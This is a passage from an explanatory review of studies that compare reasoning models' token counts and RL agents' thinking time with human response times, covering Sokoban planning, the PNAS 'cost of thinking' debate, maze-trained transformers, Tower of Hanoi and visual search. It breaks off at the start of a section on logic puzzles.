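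Guez and colleagues proposed identifying planning by its effects on behaviour, whereas many definitions require explicit look-ahead with a model of the situation. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to think. To test the effect of time, they made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The level did not change, so the agent received no new information, but its internal state kept updating. With this extra time, it solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network showed no such gain. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found the same kind of gain on both medium and hard levels with up to five extra steps.

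Better results from added steps are stronger evidence of computation than a long pause, because idle time would lengthen a pause without improving the results. The experimenter also sets the length of the pause, so difficult levels cannot cause both the long pauses and the failures. The agent could not have recalled complete solutions to the test levels, because they were not among the training levels.

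However, the gain does not show that the agent compares alternatives. Another minute also helps a person who is halfway through a long multiplication or trying to remember a name. A lack of gain would not show that an agent recalls its plans either, because it might have finished planning before the extra steps began.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the same kind of network and looked for a plan in its internal state. They fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the direction in which a box would next leave each square. The probe predicted over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. To check that the network uses this information, they altered its internal state so that the probe predicted a different direction. The network then moved the box in that direction in 49 per cent of cases.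 The figure was 83 per cent when they tried all three other directions and counted success with any that did not obviously trap the box.

The plan that the probe extracted became longer and more accurate during forced thinking steps. The agent solved some levels only with these extra steps, and without them it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm that examines possible positions until it finds the shortest solution. The number of thinking steps the agent needed to solve a level did not correlate with the number of positions A* examined, but levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. This suggests that the agent's thinking time depends more on the length of the plan than on the number of alternatives, as it would if the agent extended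 and corrected one plan at a time. On one level the agent dropped an early plan for another, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it held several plans at once or scored them against each other. They have low confidence in the conclusion that the agent does not search, since it might search differently from A*.

The trained agent also delays without being forced to. Every step carries a small penalty, yet the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first few steps of a level. Its plan is worse than average when such a circle begins, and improves about 60 per cent faster during the circle than at comparable moments. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long standstill, the agent then followed the same path as it had after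 the circle for at least 30 steps in 60 per cent of levels. In most cases, then, the agent needed the extra time rather than the movement. A few circles may be accidental, since the plan did not always improve faster during them.

### Search, uncertainty and slow recall

A planner might pause for a long time because it is searching deeply, because the options are hard to tell apart, or because it is slow to recall a stored plan. These explanations make partly different predictions.

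| Reason for the pause | Where pauses should be longest | What added time should do |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper search | Where the merits of a move appear only several moves later | Improve choices, especially where the plan has to be long |
| Greater uncertainty | Where several options look about equally good, even if the first impression is right | Often leave the choice unchanged |
| Slower recall | Where the planner has a weak memory of the problem, or confuses it with similar ones | Improve choices on familiar problems only |

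Uncertainty can make a planner pause whether or not it searches during the pause. The chess player who takes a long time to confirm her first impression may be searching, or she may be hesitating between two moves without looking any further ahead. In Jensen and colleagues' network, forced simulations shortened the routes and also reduced uncertainty about the next step, so search and uncertainty were closely linked.

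Slow recall could also produce part of the curve that Russek and colleagues found. Chess players are likely to memorise openings in which the natural move is a mistake, and computation has a high benefit in those positions. A player struggling to remember the right reply would pause longest where search would also help most. Leaving out the first 14 moves reduces this problem but does not remove it. Lichess keeps full records of its games, so a researcher could look for positions that a player has met before. If the player recalls her move, her thinking time should fall with each encounter and stop depending on the benefit of computation, just as the slope in alphabet arithmetic fell for problems people had practised. In positions she has never met, her thinking time should still depend on that benefit.

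## Studies comparing token counts with human response times

Russek and colleagues compared chess players' thinking times with the gains a chess program found by searching. Other researchers compare people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens a model uses on the same problems. They check whether the model uses the most tokens on the problems that take people longest.

### Seven tasks and one reasoning model

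The study that started the current debate is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and three colleagues published in the journal *PNAS* in November 2025. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and they repeated the analysis with five others. People and models solved problems from seven tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, reused six of the tasks and list their sizes:

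| Task | What the solver does | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric arithmetic | Calculates with numbers in digits | 84 | 60 for both arithmetic tasks |
| Verbal arithmetic | Calculates with numbers in words | 84 | 60 for both arithmetic tasks |
| Syllogisms | Solves problems in deductive logic | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | Judges whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | Infers how A relates to C from A–B and B–C | 84 | 310 |
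| Intuitive reasoning | Judges causes in short descriptions | 144 | 58 |

The seventh task consists of puzzles from the ARC challenge. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Hu and Wang left this task out because they consider it visual.

Within each task, de Varda and colleagues correlated the number of tokens R1 wrote for a problem with the average time taken by the people who solved it. Davidson's *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (2025) reports that the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, and Hu and Wang give their mean as 0.57. At 0.57, a linear fit accounts for about a third of the variation between problems. De Varda and colleagues also averaged times and token counts over each task, and the correlation across the seven tasks was 0.97. Arithmetic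 took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the ARC puzzles took the most of both.

An earlier draft covered four kinds of reasoning, and its abstract concluded that reasoning models "mirror core features of problem and task complexity in human cognition". In *The cost of thinking*, Fedorenko told MIT News that the convergence was striking because developers only want models to perform well and don't care whether they work as people do. According to the article, the team does not think the match means that models recreate human intelligence, and still wants to know whether they represent information as the brain does.

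### Why seven averages are weaker evidence than single problems

The correlation of 0.97 across the seven task averages is weaker evidence than the lower correlations within tasks. If someone randomly shuffled R1's token counts among the problems within each task, the averages and the correlation between them would not change, even though the token counts would no longer be related to which sums or syllogisms people found hard. The correlations within tasks would drop to about zero.

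The seven tasks also differ in many ways. An ARC puzzle has more to look at than a sum, takes more steps and needs a longer answer. Each of these differences could lengthen both response times and traces, and seven points are too few to separate their effects statistically. So few points also make the correlation of 0.97 imprecise. By the usual formula, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.80 to nearly 1.

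Problems within one task share a format and answer type, so a correlation between token counts and response times across those problems is harder to attribute to either. The correlation can still arise because some problems have more text than others.

### Dujmović on similar profiles and different mechanisms

*PNAS* published three letters criticising the study in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. In the first, Marin Dujmović argued that two systems can have correlated behaviour without sharing a mechanism. According to Hu and Wang's summary of the exchange, he used an analogy between a bird and a car. The idea may be that both take longer over longer journeys, so their travel times would correlate closely even though they move by different mechanisms.

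De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is an empirical fact worth explaining, and that they claim it at the rational level, not the algorithmic level. An algorithmic-level claim is about the steps a solver takes, while a rational-level claim is about how a solver with limited resources should divide its effort among problems. Two solvers that both divide their effort well will put more effort into the same problems, even if they take different steps to solve them.

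Telling retrieval from computation is a question about steps, so the reply concedes the point that matters here. A correlation of 0.57 shows a much weaker resemblance than the one between Townsend's serial and parallel processes, and it meets only part of Pylyshyn's condition for a good model of human thinking.

### Vankov and colleagues on changing the length of the trace

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, changed the length of the traces instead of only measuring it. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on six of the tasks. They set its effort to low, medium or high, or removed the trace altogether. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six tasks. On 12 one-digit and two-digit arithmetic problems from the original study, people needed more time for the two-digit problems,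 but the model wrote about as many tokens for both.

Vankov and colleagues argue that if the tokens reflected the work a problem requires, adding or removing them should have changed the model's accuracy. A person who has to answer faster than usual should make more mistakes, but a model that does equally well without a trace did not need the tokens it usually writes. It must have recalled the answer or computed it within the network, and the length of its usual trace is a poor guide to either process.

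The result is less decisive where a model already answers almost every problem correctly, since more tokens cannot raise its accuracy much. The comparison between low and high effort is also weak evidence if the effort setting barely changes the length of the trace, as Hu and Wang later found for the same model. Removing the trace is a much larger change, and its effect on accuracy is harder to explain away.

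In reply, de Varda and colleagues maintained that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length reflects the main things that make a problem complex. They compared easier and harder arithmetic problems along four dimensions. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues attributed long traces for trivial sums such as 2 + 2 to a floor effect. A trace always contains some text that doesn't depend on the problem, such as a restatement of the question, which can hide a small difference between two easy sums.

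Hu and Wang repeated the arithmetic comparison with gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, at low, medium and high effort. They compared addition with subtraction, sums without a carry with sums that need one, problems with two numbers with problems with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. They ran each comparison in digits and in words, which gave 16 comparisons across the two models at each effort setting. The models used more tokens on the harder problems in all 16 comparisons at low and medium effort and in 15 at high effort, the same direction as the difference in human response times. The exception was the smaller model's comparison of one-digit and two-digit problems in words at high effort. Vankov and colleagues had found little or no difference for the same kind of contrast.

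The total of 47 out of 48 overstates the evidence, because the models wrote almost the same number of tokens on arithmetic at all three settings. The 48 comparisons are closer to 16 results that Hu and Wang measured three times. Some of the contrasts, such as two numbers versus three, also change the length of the question, so a model may write more tokens because it copies the question into its trace.

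Carrying is the most informative contrast because it doesn't change the length of the question. For example, 47 + 25 requires a carry and 42 + 25 does not, but both are equally long. People took reliably longer over carries when the numbers were in digits, but not when they were in words. The larger model also wrote more tokens for carries in digits at all three settings. Hu and Wang take the weak effect in words as a further point of agreement between people and models, but a significant effect in digits and a non-significant one in words need not differ significantly from each other. Even so, a rule such as "write more when the question is longer" would not produce the carry effect. The effect suggests that the larger model's trace follows the usual procedure for addition, in which a carry is an extra step, rather than searching for an answer.

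### An effort setting that hardly changed effort

Hu and Wang mainly wanted to find out whether the match between a model's token counts and human response times depends on how long the model reasons. They thought that if the match came from computation, it might grow with reasoning effort, or peak at medium effort because a model then neither rushes nor overthinks. Alternatively, effort might make no difference because training had already fixed how the model divides its tokens among problems.

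The correlations hardly changed across effort settings. Within tasks, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.87 for the smaller model and from 0.27 to 0.91 for the larger one. Their average over tasks and models was about 0.51 at each setting. The correlations across the six task averages were 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892 at low, medium and high effort.

Hu and Wang calculated Bayes factors to assess the evidence that effort made no difference. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if two conditions differ, divided by their probability if the conditions are the same. The three factors were 0.41, 0.43 and 0.42, so the data were a little more than twice as probable if effort made no difference. The result is inconclusive, because by the convention Hu and Wang followed, a factor must be below one third to count as even moderate evidence for no difference. Each test used only 12 pairs, one for each combination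 of model and task.

The effort setting also changed trace length only modestly. On arithmetic, the average trace was about as long at high effort as at low effort. It changed more on formal logic and relational reasoning, but still little compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang had written beforehand that a stable correlation would be uninformative if trace length did not change. They concluded from these results that the setting is an upper limit on the number of tokens and does not affect problems whose traces end well below it. This reading is plausible and agrees with their title, but they did not test it by checking whether longer traces stop at the limit.

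The correlations might have stayed the same even with an effective effort setting. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithms of token counts with the logarithms of response times, so if high effort doubled the length of every trace, the logarithm of each token count would rise by the same amount and the correlation would not change. It would change only if the setting added proportionally more tokens to some problems than to others. A model that had learned to write at length whenever a problem looks hard would also keep its correlation with human times at every setting. The stable correlations therefore do not favour computation over such a habit, although Hu and Wang suggest that a coincidental correlation would not survive the manipulation.

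### Hu on traces as scaffolding

Before this study, Yueqing Hu had written one of the three letters, arguing that a reasoning trace may act as scaffolding that makes the right answer more probable without recording the steps that lead to it. The number of tokens in the trace would then not measure the number of reasoning steps.

De Varda and colleagues answered that a trace can be a useful measure of how much computation a problem takes even if it is not faithful. Psychologists who ask people to think aloud do not assume that the words are a complete record of the thinking either. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the real computation probably takes place in an abstract form inside the network.

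This is a good defence of the claim that trace length predicts human response times, and anyone can check that claim without reading a trace. But it doesn't help anyone infer computation from the length. If the text is not a record of the reasoning, its length shows how much processing took place but not what the processing was for. A model could use fifty tokens to work out an intermediate result or to restate the question.

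Hu and Wang argue that the carry effect limits how unfaithful traces can be, because scaffolding should depend only on coarse features such as the length of the question. But scaffolding need not depend only on these, since a text that helps a network add correctly might well be longer for a sum with a carry.

### Everyday explanations and the length of the question

The tasks in the *PNAS* study were mostly formal, and a model might have learned which forms are difficult. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) used a task with no such forms. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for some observations. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Solvers have to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance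 (the correct answer).

In Arthur's experiment, 120 people each answered 40 of 160 such problems, and seven reasoning models and one ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3, answered all 160. The problems were 19 to 70 words long, and people took longer on the longer ones (the correlation between length and response time was 0.67).

Length alone can make tokens and times rise together. Suppose that a model's token counts correlate at 0.5 with the length of the question, because the model repeats parts of it, and that nothing else connects the tokens with human times. The expected correlation between tokens and times is then 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.33, even though the model has not responded to difficulty at all. A partial correlation removes this contribution. If r(T,C) is the correlation of time with tokens, r(T,L) that of time with length, and r(C,L) that of tokens with length, it is

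[r(T,C) − r(T,L) × r(C,L)] / √[(1 − r(T,L)²) × (1 − r(C,L)²)],

which is zero in the invented case.

With this control, the correlation with human times was 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b, 0.41 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.23 for the weakest reasoning model. Reading time alone therefore doesn't explain the match. Noise in the data limits how much of the variation in human times any predictor could explain, and the best model accounted for at most 35 per cent of that explainable variation.

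Part of the gap came from noise in the models. A model may use more tokens on one attempt at a problem than on another, just as a person may take longer. Arthur ran gpt-oss-20b 25 times on each problem with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Its average token count gave a correlation of 0.55, up from 0.41 for a single run without randomness. The earlier within-task correlations may therefore have been too low.

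Arthur also compared low and high effort on gpt-oss-20b. The correlation with human times was 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high effort, a difference well within what chance could produce. Accuracy rose from 54 to 69 per cent on the third of the problems that people found hardest, but did not rise on the easiest third. This partly answers Vankov and colleagues, since extra effort can raise accuracy on problems that a model would otherwise often get wrong.

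Arthur argues that because the evidence in this task leaves the answer open, a model has no formal shortcut for mimicking effort without searching for an explanation. But a model can rate two explanations as almost equally plausible without searching, and may then write more. Arthur also notes that the problems come from a public collection that may have been in the models' training data, but argues that models with stored answers would have been right nearly every time. Instead, the models tended to fail on the same problems as people. On the problems that R1 got wrong, people were right only 48 per cent of the time, slightly below chance. Some of those problems may have doubtful official answers, which would explain why both people and models missed them.

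### Decisions with no correct answer

Content moderation is a different kind of test because it has no definitive right answers. Davidson asked 1,854 people which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Each person judged 15 pairs. The posts varied in topic, slur (if any), the user's identity, replies and number of likes. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs.

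Davidson set the difficulty in advance instead of inferring it from how long people took. When only one of two posts contains a racist slur, a solver can decide on that basis alone, but when both contain the same slur, the solver has to weigh something else. People took 31 per cent longer over pairs with the same slur than over other pairs, and the models used between 51 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306 per cent (Qwen 3.5 9B) more tokens. The posts shared a format and were similar in length, and Davidson controlled for the small remaining differences, so longer questions cannot explain the result.

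The size of the correlation between human times and token counts depended heavily on how Davidson grouped the decisions:

| Grouping | Number of groups | Correlation for the six models | Highest possible, given noise in human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single decisions) | 27,071 | 0.15 to 0.19 | not estimated |
| Same slurs, topics and user identities | 4,284 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Same slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
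| Same slurs | 28 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

A single response time includes time spent reading, being distracted and moving a hand. Averaging removes much of this noise but does not by itself raise the correlation, which stayed between 0.14 and 0.19 when Davidson sorted the decisions into random groups of the same sizes. The correlation rose only when the decisions in each group had slurs in common, which shows that people and models responded to the same feature of the task. Since that feature accounts for most of the differences between the 28 groups, any two solvers that respond to it will produce a high correlation.

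Summaries of Gemini's reasoning give some idea of what the extra tokens contained. Raters coded 200 summaries, half of them for pairs of posts with the same slur. The summaries mentioned the posts' topic for 95 per cent of the same-slur pairs and 78 per cent of the others, and they also mentioned replies and likes more often for same-slur pairs. This fits a procedure that checks the most offensive word first and considers other details only when the words do not decide the comparison, which would take more steps on harder pairs. However, Davidson grants that the summaries may be rationalisations.

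Models and people did not make similar choices just because they showed similar patterns of effort. Where a model wrote its longest traces, it picked the same post as the person in only 51 to 63 per cent of cases, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Where it wrote its shortest, they agreed in 75 to 95 per cent of cases. Each pair had only one human judge, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between people.

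*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports a weaker match on ARC puzzles, which are the closest to search of the original seven tasks because the solver has to find the rule. For five reasoning models, the rank correlation between trace length and human time across puzzles was between 0.16 and 0.30. People and models also differed in whether their longer attempts were the successful ones. As the title puts it, people disengage and models persist, so a long attempt may indicate different things in people and in models.

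### Long solutions in the training text

Vankov and colleagues suggest that all these correlations could arise because models learn from texts that pair harder problems with longer solutions. A model may be reproducing that pattern without doing any more computation on the harder problems. This is close to Pylyshyn's tacit-knowledge explanation of mental scanning.

Models already wrote longer answers to harder problems before DeepSeek-R1. HARP, a 2024 paper introducing a benchmark of several thousand problems from American mathematics competitions, reported this pattern in models from various companies, including models not trained for reasoning. Length can therefore rise with difficulty without such training. This doesn't show that the models were copying a pattern of length, because harder competition problems usually take more steps, and a model that writes out those steps will write more.

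Arthur's comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 partly tests whether training for reasoning strengthens the match between token counts and human response times, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3 by reinforcement learning. When Arthur asked V3 to think step by step, its token counts correlated with human times at 0.20, compared with 0.33 for R1, a difference within chance. On the ARC puzzles, V3's correlation was −0.05, lower than that of any of the five reasoning models. So the training may strengthen the match, at least on puzzles unlike ordinary text, but the evidence is thin. Davidson suggests a cleaner comparison between models trained from the same starting point with and without reinforcement learning.

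Davidson also objects that reasoning models learn only partly by imitation. In reinforcement learning, long traces can persist on hard problems because short ones failed. Token counts also matched human response times on moderation decisions, which have no verifiable answers and which the models are unlikely to have memorised. If the match came only from copying, models trained to imitate another model's traces should match human times as well as the original does, but Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which they matched less well.

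These points count against the idea that models have stored a length for each problem. As Davidson acknowledges, they don't rule out a general habit of writing more about close comparisons. He replies that length would still be informative about which decisions are difficult, which is enough for his purpose of helping moderators find the cases that need a human reviewer. But we can't infer from length alone how a model reached its answer, since the model could have this habit whether or not the extra text changes its decision.

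### Human times as a standard of comparison

A match with human times could help to identify a model's process only if the human process were already known. For several of these tasks it isn't. Psychologists still disagree about why adults' times rise even on small sums, and a model whose tokens matched those times would be no easier to interpret. Averages over people are a further difficulty, since a group's average may combine several methods, as Siegler found for children. A match could come about in at least four ways:

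| What people do | What the model does | Why the two costs rise together |
|---|---|---|
| Work through the steps | Works through the steps in its trace | The same problems need more steps |
| Work through the steps | Recalls the answer and writes a trace of typical length | Problems with more steps have longer written solutions |
| Recall answers, more slowly for unfamiliar problems | Writes more about problems unlike those in its training | The same problems are unfamiliar to both |
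| Hesitate between close options | Writes more when neither option stands out | The same options are close for both |

The first case is the only one in which both the people and the model compute the answer through the steps that their response times and token counts seem to measure. None of the studies rules out the other three cases in general, though individual results count against some of them. For example, the carry effect is hard to explain by hesitation between options.

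The variation in token counts is enough, without any human data, to rule out a model that spends the same number of tokens on every problem in a task, as one might expect if it simply looked up each answer and stated it. The match with human response times adds evidence that the same things make problems harder for people and models, but those things include unfamiliarity as well as the number of steps. To separate the two, an experimenter needs problems whose number of steps she knows beforehand and whose familiarity she can vary independently, such as mazes or unusual sums.

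## Token counts on problems of controlled size and familiarity

An experimenter who generates problems with a program can calculate how many steps each one needs and control how closely it resembles the problems in a model's training data.

### A model trained on written-out searches

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on mazes, so they knew all its training data. They generated 500,000 mazes on 30 by 30 grids and solved each with A*, the search algorithm that Taufeeque and colleagues compared with their Sokoban agent, recording every operation the algorithm performed. The model learned to read a maze, write out such a record as its reasoning trace, and then give the path.

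A* keeps a list of squares that it has reached but not yet examined. It scores each one by adding the number of steps taken from the start and an estimate of the steps remaining. In this study, the estimate was the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* examines the square with the lowest score, adds that square's free neighbours to the list, and repeats until it examines the goal. The estimate never exceeds the true distance, so A* finds a shortest path. A* is a known procedure for generating and comparing alternatives, so a model that carries it out is searching for a path but doesn't have to search for a method.

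Palod and colleagues give an example on an empty grid, with the start at (18, 11) and the goal at (15, 12):

| Square examined | Steps so far | Estimated steps left | Squares added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| (18, 11) | 0 | 4 | (17, 11), (19, 11), (18, 10), (18, 12) |
| (17, 11) | 1 | 3 | (16, 11), (17, 10), (17, 12) |
| (18, 12) | 1 | 3 | (19, 12), (18, 13) |
| (16, 11) | 2 | 2 | (15, 11), (16, 10), (16, 12) |
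| (17, 12) | 2 | 2 | (17, 13) |
| (15, 11) | 3 | 1 | (14, 11), (15, 10), (15, 12) |
| (16, 12) | 3 | 1 | (16, 13) |
| (15, 12) | 4 | 0 | none, because this is the goal |

The path has only four steps, but A* examined eight squares and added seventeen to its list, so the trace contains 25 operations. Palod and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of operations, which is proportional to the length of a correct trace. They could therefore compare the length of each trace the model wrote with the length it should have had.

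### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which draws at random from all mazes without loops, so exactly one route connects any two squares. The researchers tested the model on 1,000 new Wilson mazes, 1,000 of each of four other kinds, and 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, gives the share of each of the five kinds of maze that the model solved.

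| Kind of maze | Structure | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | Corridors, no loops | 79.9% |
| Kruskal | Corridors with many short dead ends, no loops | 83.2% |
| Depth-first | Long corridors with few branches, no loops | 54.0% |
| Drunkard's walk | Open chambers and loops | 0% |
| Searchformer-style | Walls scattered over 30 to 50 per cent of the grid, loops | 0% |
| Empty grid | No obstacles | 5% |

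On new Wilson mazes, the model almost always wrote longer traces when the correct traces were longer. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the lengths, was 0.98 on these mazes and 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes. The ordinary (Pearson) correlations were 0.40 and 0.02, respectively.

The gap between the rank correlation of 0.98 and the Pearson correlation of 0.40 probably comes from a few traces that ran far too long. Suppose the correct traces average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 700, and the model reproduces every length exactly except on three mazes in a thousand, where it writes until it reaches its 32,000-token limit. The Pearson correlation would drop from 1 to about 0.4, while the rank correlation would stay above 0.99.

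Palod and colleagues concluded that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it requires. They described the match between trace length and computation on familiar mazes as approximate recall. But the model cannot have stored the answers to the new Wilson mazes, because the 500,000 training mazes are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A checking program accepted 97.7 per cent of its traces for the new mazes it solved as valid runs of A*. This looks more like a learned procedure that works only on mazes of a certain kind than like recall.

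The model may fail on empty grids because it never had to learn to check whether a square is already on the list. In the example above, (17, 12) is a free neighbour of (18, 12), but A* does not add it again because it is already listed. This cannot happen in a maze without loops, where no square can be reached in two ways. Nobody has tested this explanation. Empty grids can also require a lot of work from A*. If the goal is ten rows and ten columns from the start and A* breaks ties as it did in the example, it examines all 121 squares in the rectangle between them.

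The correlation of 0.02 comes only from failed attempts, since the model solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes. Once a trace has gone wrong, there is little reason for its length to match that of a correct search. Sternberg excluded error trials from his response times for a similar reason. A better test would use unfamiliar mazes that the model can still solve. The group also trained a second model on Searchformer-style mazes, and it solved between 20 and 62 per cent of each of the five kinds. Across all five kinds, the rank correlation between its trace lengths and the correct ones was 0.51, and the Pearson correlation was 0.20.

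Mazes can also be unfamiliar because of their size. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose correct traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 68 per cent of new mazes in that range and 73 per cent of smaller ones. Its accuracy fell to 35 per cent on mazes that needed 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16 per cent on those that needed 4,000 to 4,500, whereas a program that runs A* doesn't become less accurate as the traces get longer.

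These models learned by imitating traces, so the researchers were partly training them to match trace length closely to difficulty on familiar mazes. DeepSeek-R1 and similar models also went through reinforcement learning on many kinds of problems, which might teach a model to write more when a problem requires it. Valmeekam and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning on Wilson mazes. The share of new Wilson mazes solved rose to 89.6 per cent, but the model still solved none of the Searchformer-style ones. The correlations above come from the models before this stage, and reinforcement learning on a single kind of maze is weak evidence about the effects of training on a wide range of problems.

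### Writing moves and finding them

A solver who knows the recipe for the Tower of Hanoi still has to write out all 2^n − 1 moves for n discs. If each move takes about ten tokens, the list alone has these lengths:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens to write the moves once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 |
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

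In the Tower of Hanoi, the token count roughly doubles with each added disc, as does the time a person needs to go through the recipe. The token count is no better evidence of search than that time is.

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles at increasing sizes. According to Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size, and near that point the models spent less effort on reasoning. When Shojaee and colleagues included a recipe for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, accuracy collapsed at about the same number of discs. The recipe should have helped if the models had been failing to find a method, so they seem to have failed at carrying one out over hundreds of moves.

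In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at this puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, but almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training. The difference may not come from familiarity alone, because River Crossing's rules also make legal moves harder to find.

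Within days, Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the longest Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that the models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to save space. When he asked models for a short program that prints the moves, instead of the moves themselves, they did well with 15 discs. He also noted that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple team had counted failures on those puzzles as errors. Output limits explain only part of the result. By the estimate above, the list for ten discs takes about 10,000 tokens, well below a limit of 64,000, though a model that drafts the list several times in its trace could still reach the limit.

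Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that the length of the solution was not an obstacle, but the models still began to fail at around eight discs. On solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The number of moves in a solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

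An experimenter can measure search separately from writing by asking for a short answer, such as which disc moves on move 848 of the ten-disc solution. Someone who knows only the recipe may have to go through 848 moves. Someone who knows the pattern can halve 848 until the result is odd, which takes four halvings and so gives the fifth-smallest disc. Both give a one-word answer, so any difference in the length of their traces comes from the work done before it. The experimenter can also compare puzzles whose solutions are equally long but offer different numbers of legal choices along the way.

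### Visual search with one-word answers

Psychologists who study visual search have long used tasks with one-word answers, such as asking people whether a display of items contains a target. A red T among black Ts seems to pop out, and people find it about equally fast however many black Ts there are. When the other items are red Ls and black Ts, neither colour nor shape alone identifies the red T, and response times rise with the number of items.

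In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) gave both tasks to models that accept images, with 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters per display, and counted reasoning tokens. She generated the displays with a program, so the models could not have stored the answers. To compare the models with people, she used 75,910 published human trials. The slopes below are for displays that contain the target, and the ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

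| Solver | Single feature | Combination of features |
|---|---|---|
| People | Flat | 9.2 milliseconds per item |
| GPT-5.5 | At most 0.5 tokens per item | 4.98 tokens per item (3.91 to 6.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking | At most 0.5 tokens per item | 2.76 tokens per item (2.10 to 3.41) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | At most 0.5 tokens per item | 0.90 tokens per item (0.34 to 1.46) |

Wick could not rule out that models write more about busier images, but token counts stayed flat on the single-feature displays, which held just as many letters. She also blurred the images to check whether the models were using the extra tokens to make out small letters. GPT-5.5 used about as many tokens on sharp displays as on mildly blurred ones, or more, so poor legibility was not the main reason for the extra tokens.

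A token count that rises with the number of items doesn't show how GPT-5.5 searches. People can stop once they find the target but have to check every item before saying that it is absent. In the combination task, their response times rose by 25.7 milliseconds per item without a target, almost three times as much as with one. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, as its token count rose by 2.94 per item when the target was absent and 4.98 when it was present. Wick suggests that the model may use tokens to confirm a target it has found and give up quickly when it sees none.

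But that pattern did not hold in her next experiment, in which the models looked for a black T among black Ls and could not use colour to find it. GPT-5.5's slope was 12.5 tokens per item without a target and 3.8 with one. People also show a steeper slope when there is no target. A model that stops at the first match would produce this difference, but so would one that simply takes longer to answer "no".

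Claude Opus 4.8 sets its own amount of reasoning. On the combination task, it typically wrote about five tokens per trial, and Wick warns that its slope there is unreliable. When looking for a black T among Ls, it wrote three or four tokens at every display size and was always right. The displays were new, so the flat curve cannot be the result of retrieving stored answers. The model must have found the target within the network, which can compare many parts of an image in a single pass.

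This speed came with errors in a harder task. When the model was asked whether there was a tilted bar among vertical ones, it was right on only 51 of the 100 displays that had no tilted bar, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-5.5 got all of these right but used a median of 241 tokens on them, compared with 69 on displays of tilted bars with no vertical one. The same difficulty appeared as extra tokens in one model and as errors in the other, so a token count can be interpreted only alongside accuracy.

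Wick ran 25 trials for each combination of conditions. The models are closed, so she could not look inside them, and she could not set an equal amount of reasoning for all of them. Within those limits, her results are some of the clearest evidence that token counts change with what a task requires, because she varied the number of items while keeping the question and answer length the same.

### Logic puzzles at graded difficulty

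Berdoz and colleagues tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle, such as those in which the solver places tents next to trees under numerical constraints. A program generates each puzzle at one of four levels by changing the grid size and clue density. The table shows accuracy and average tokens, both over all attempts.

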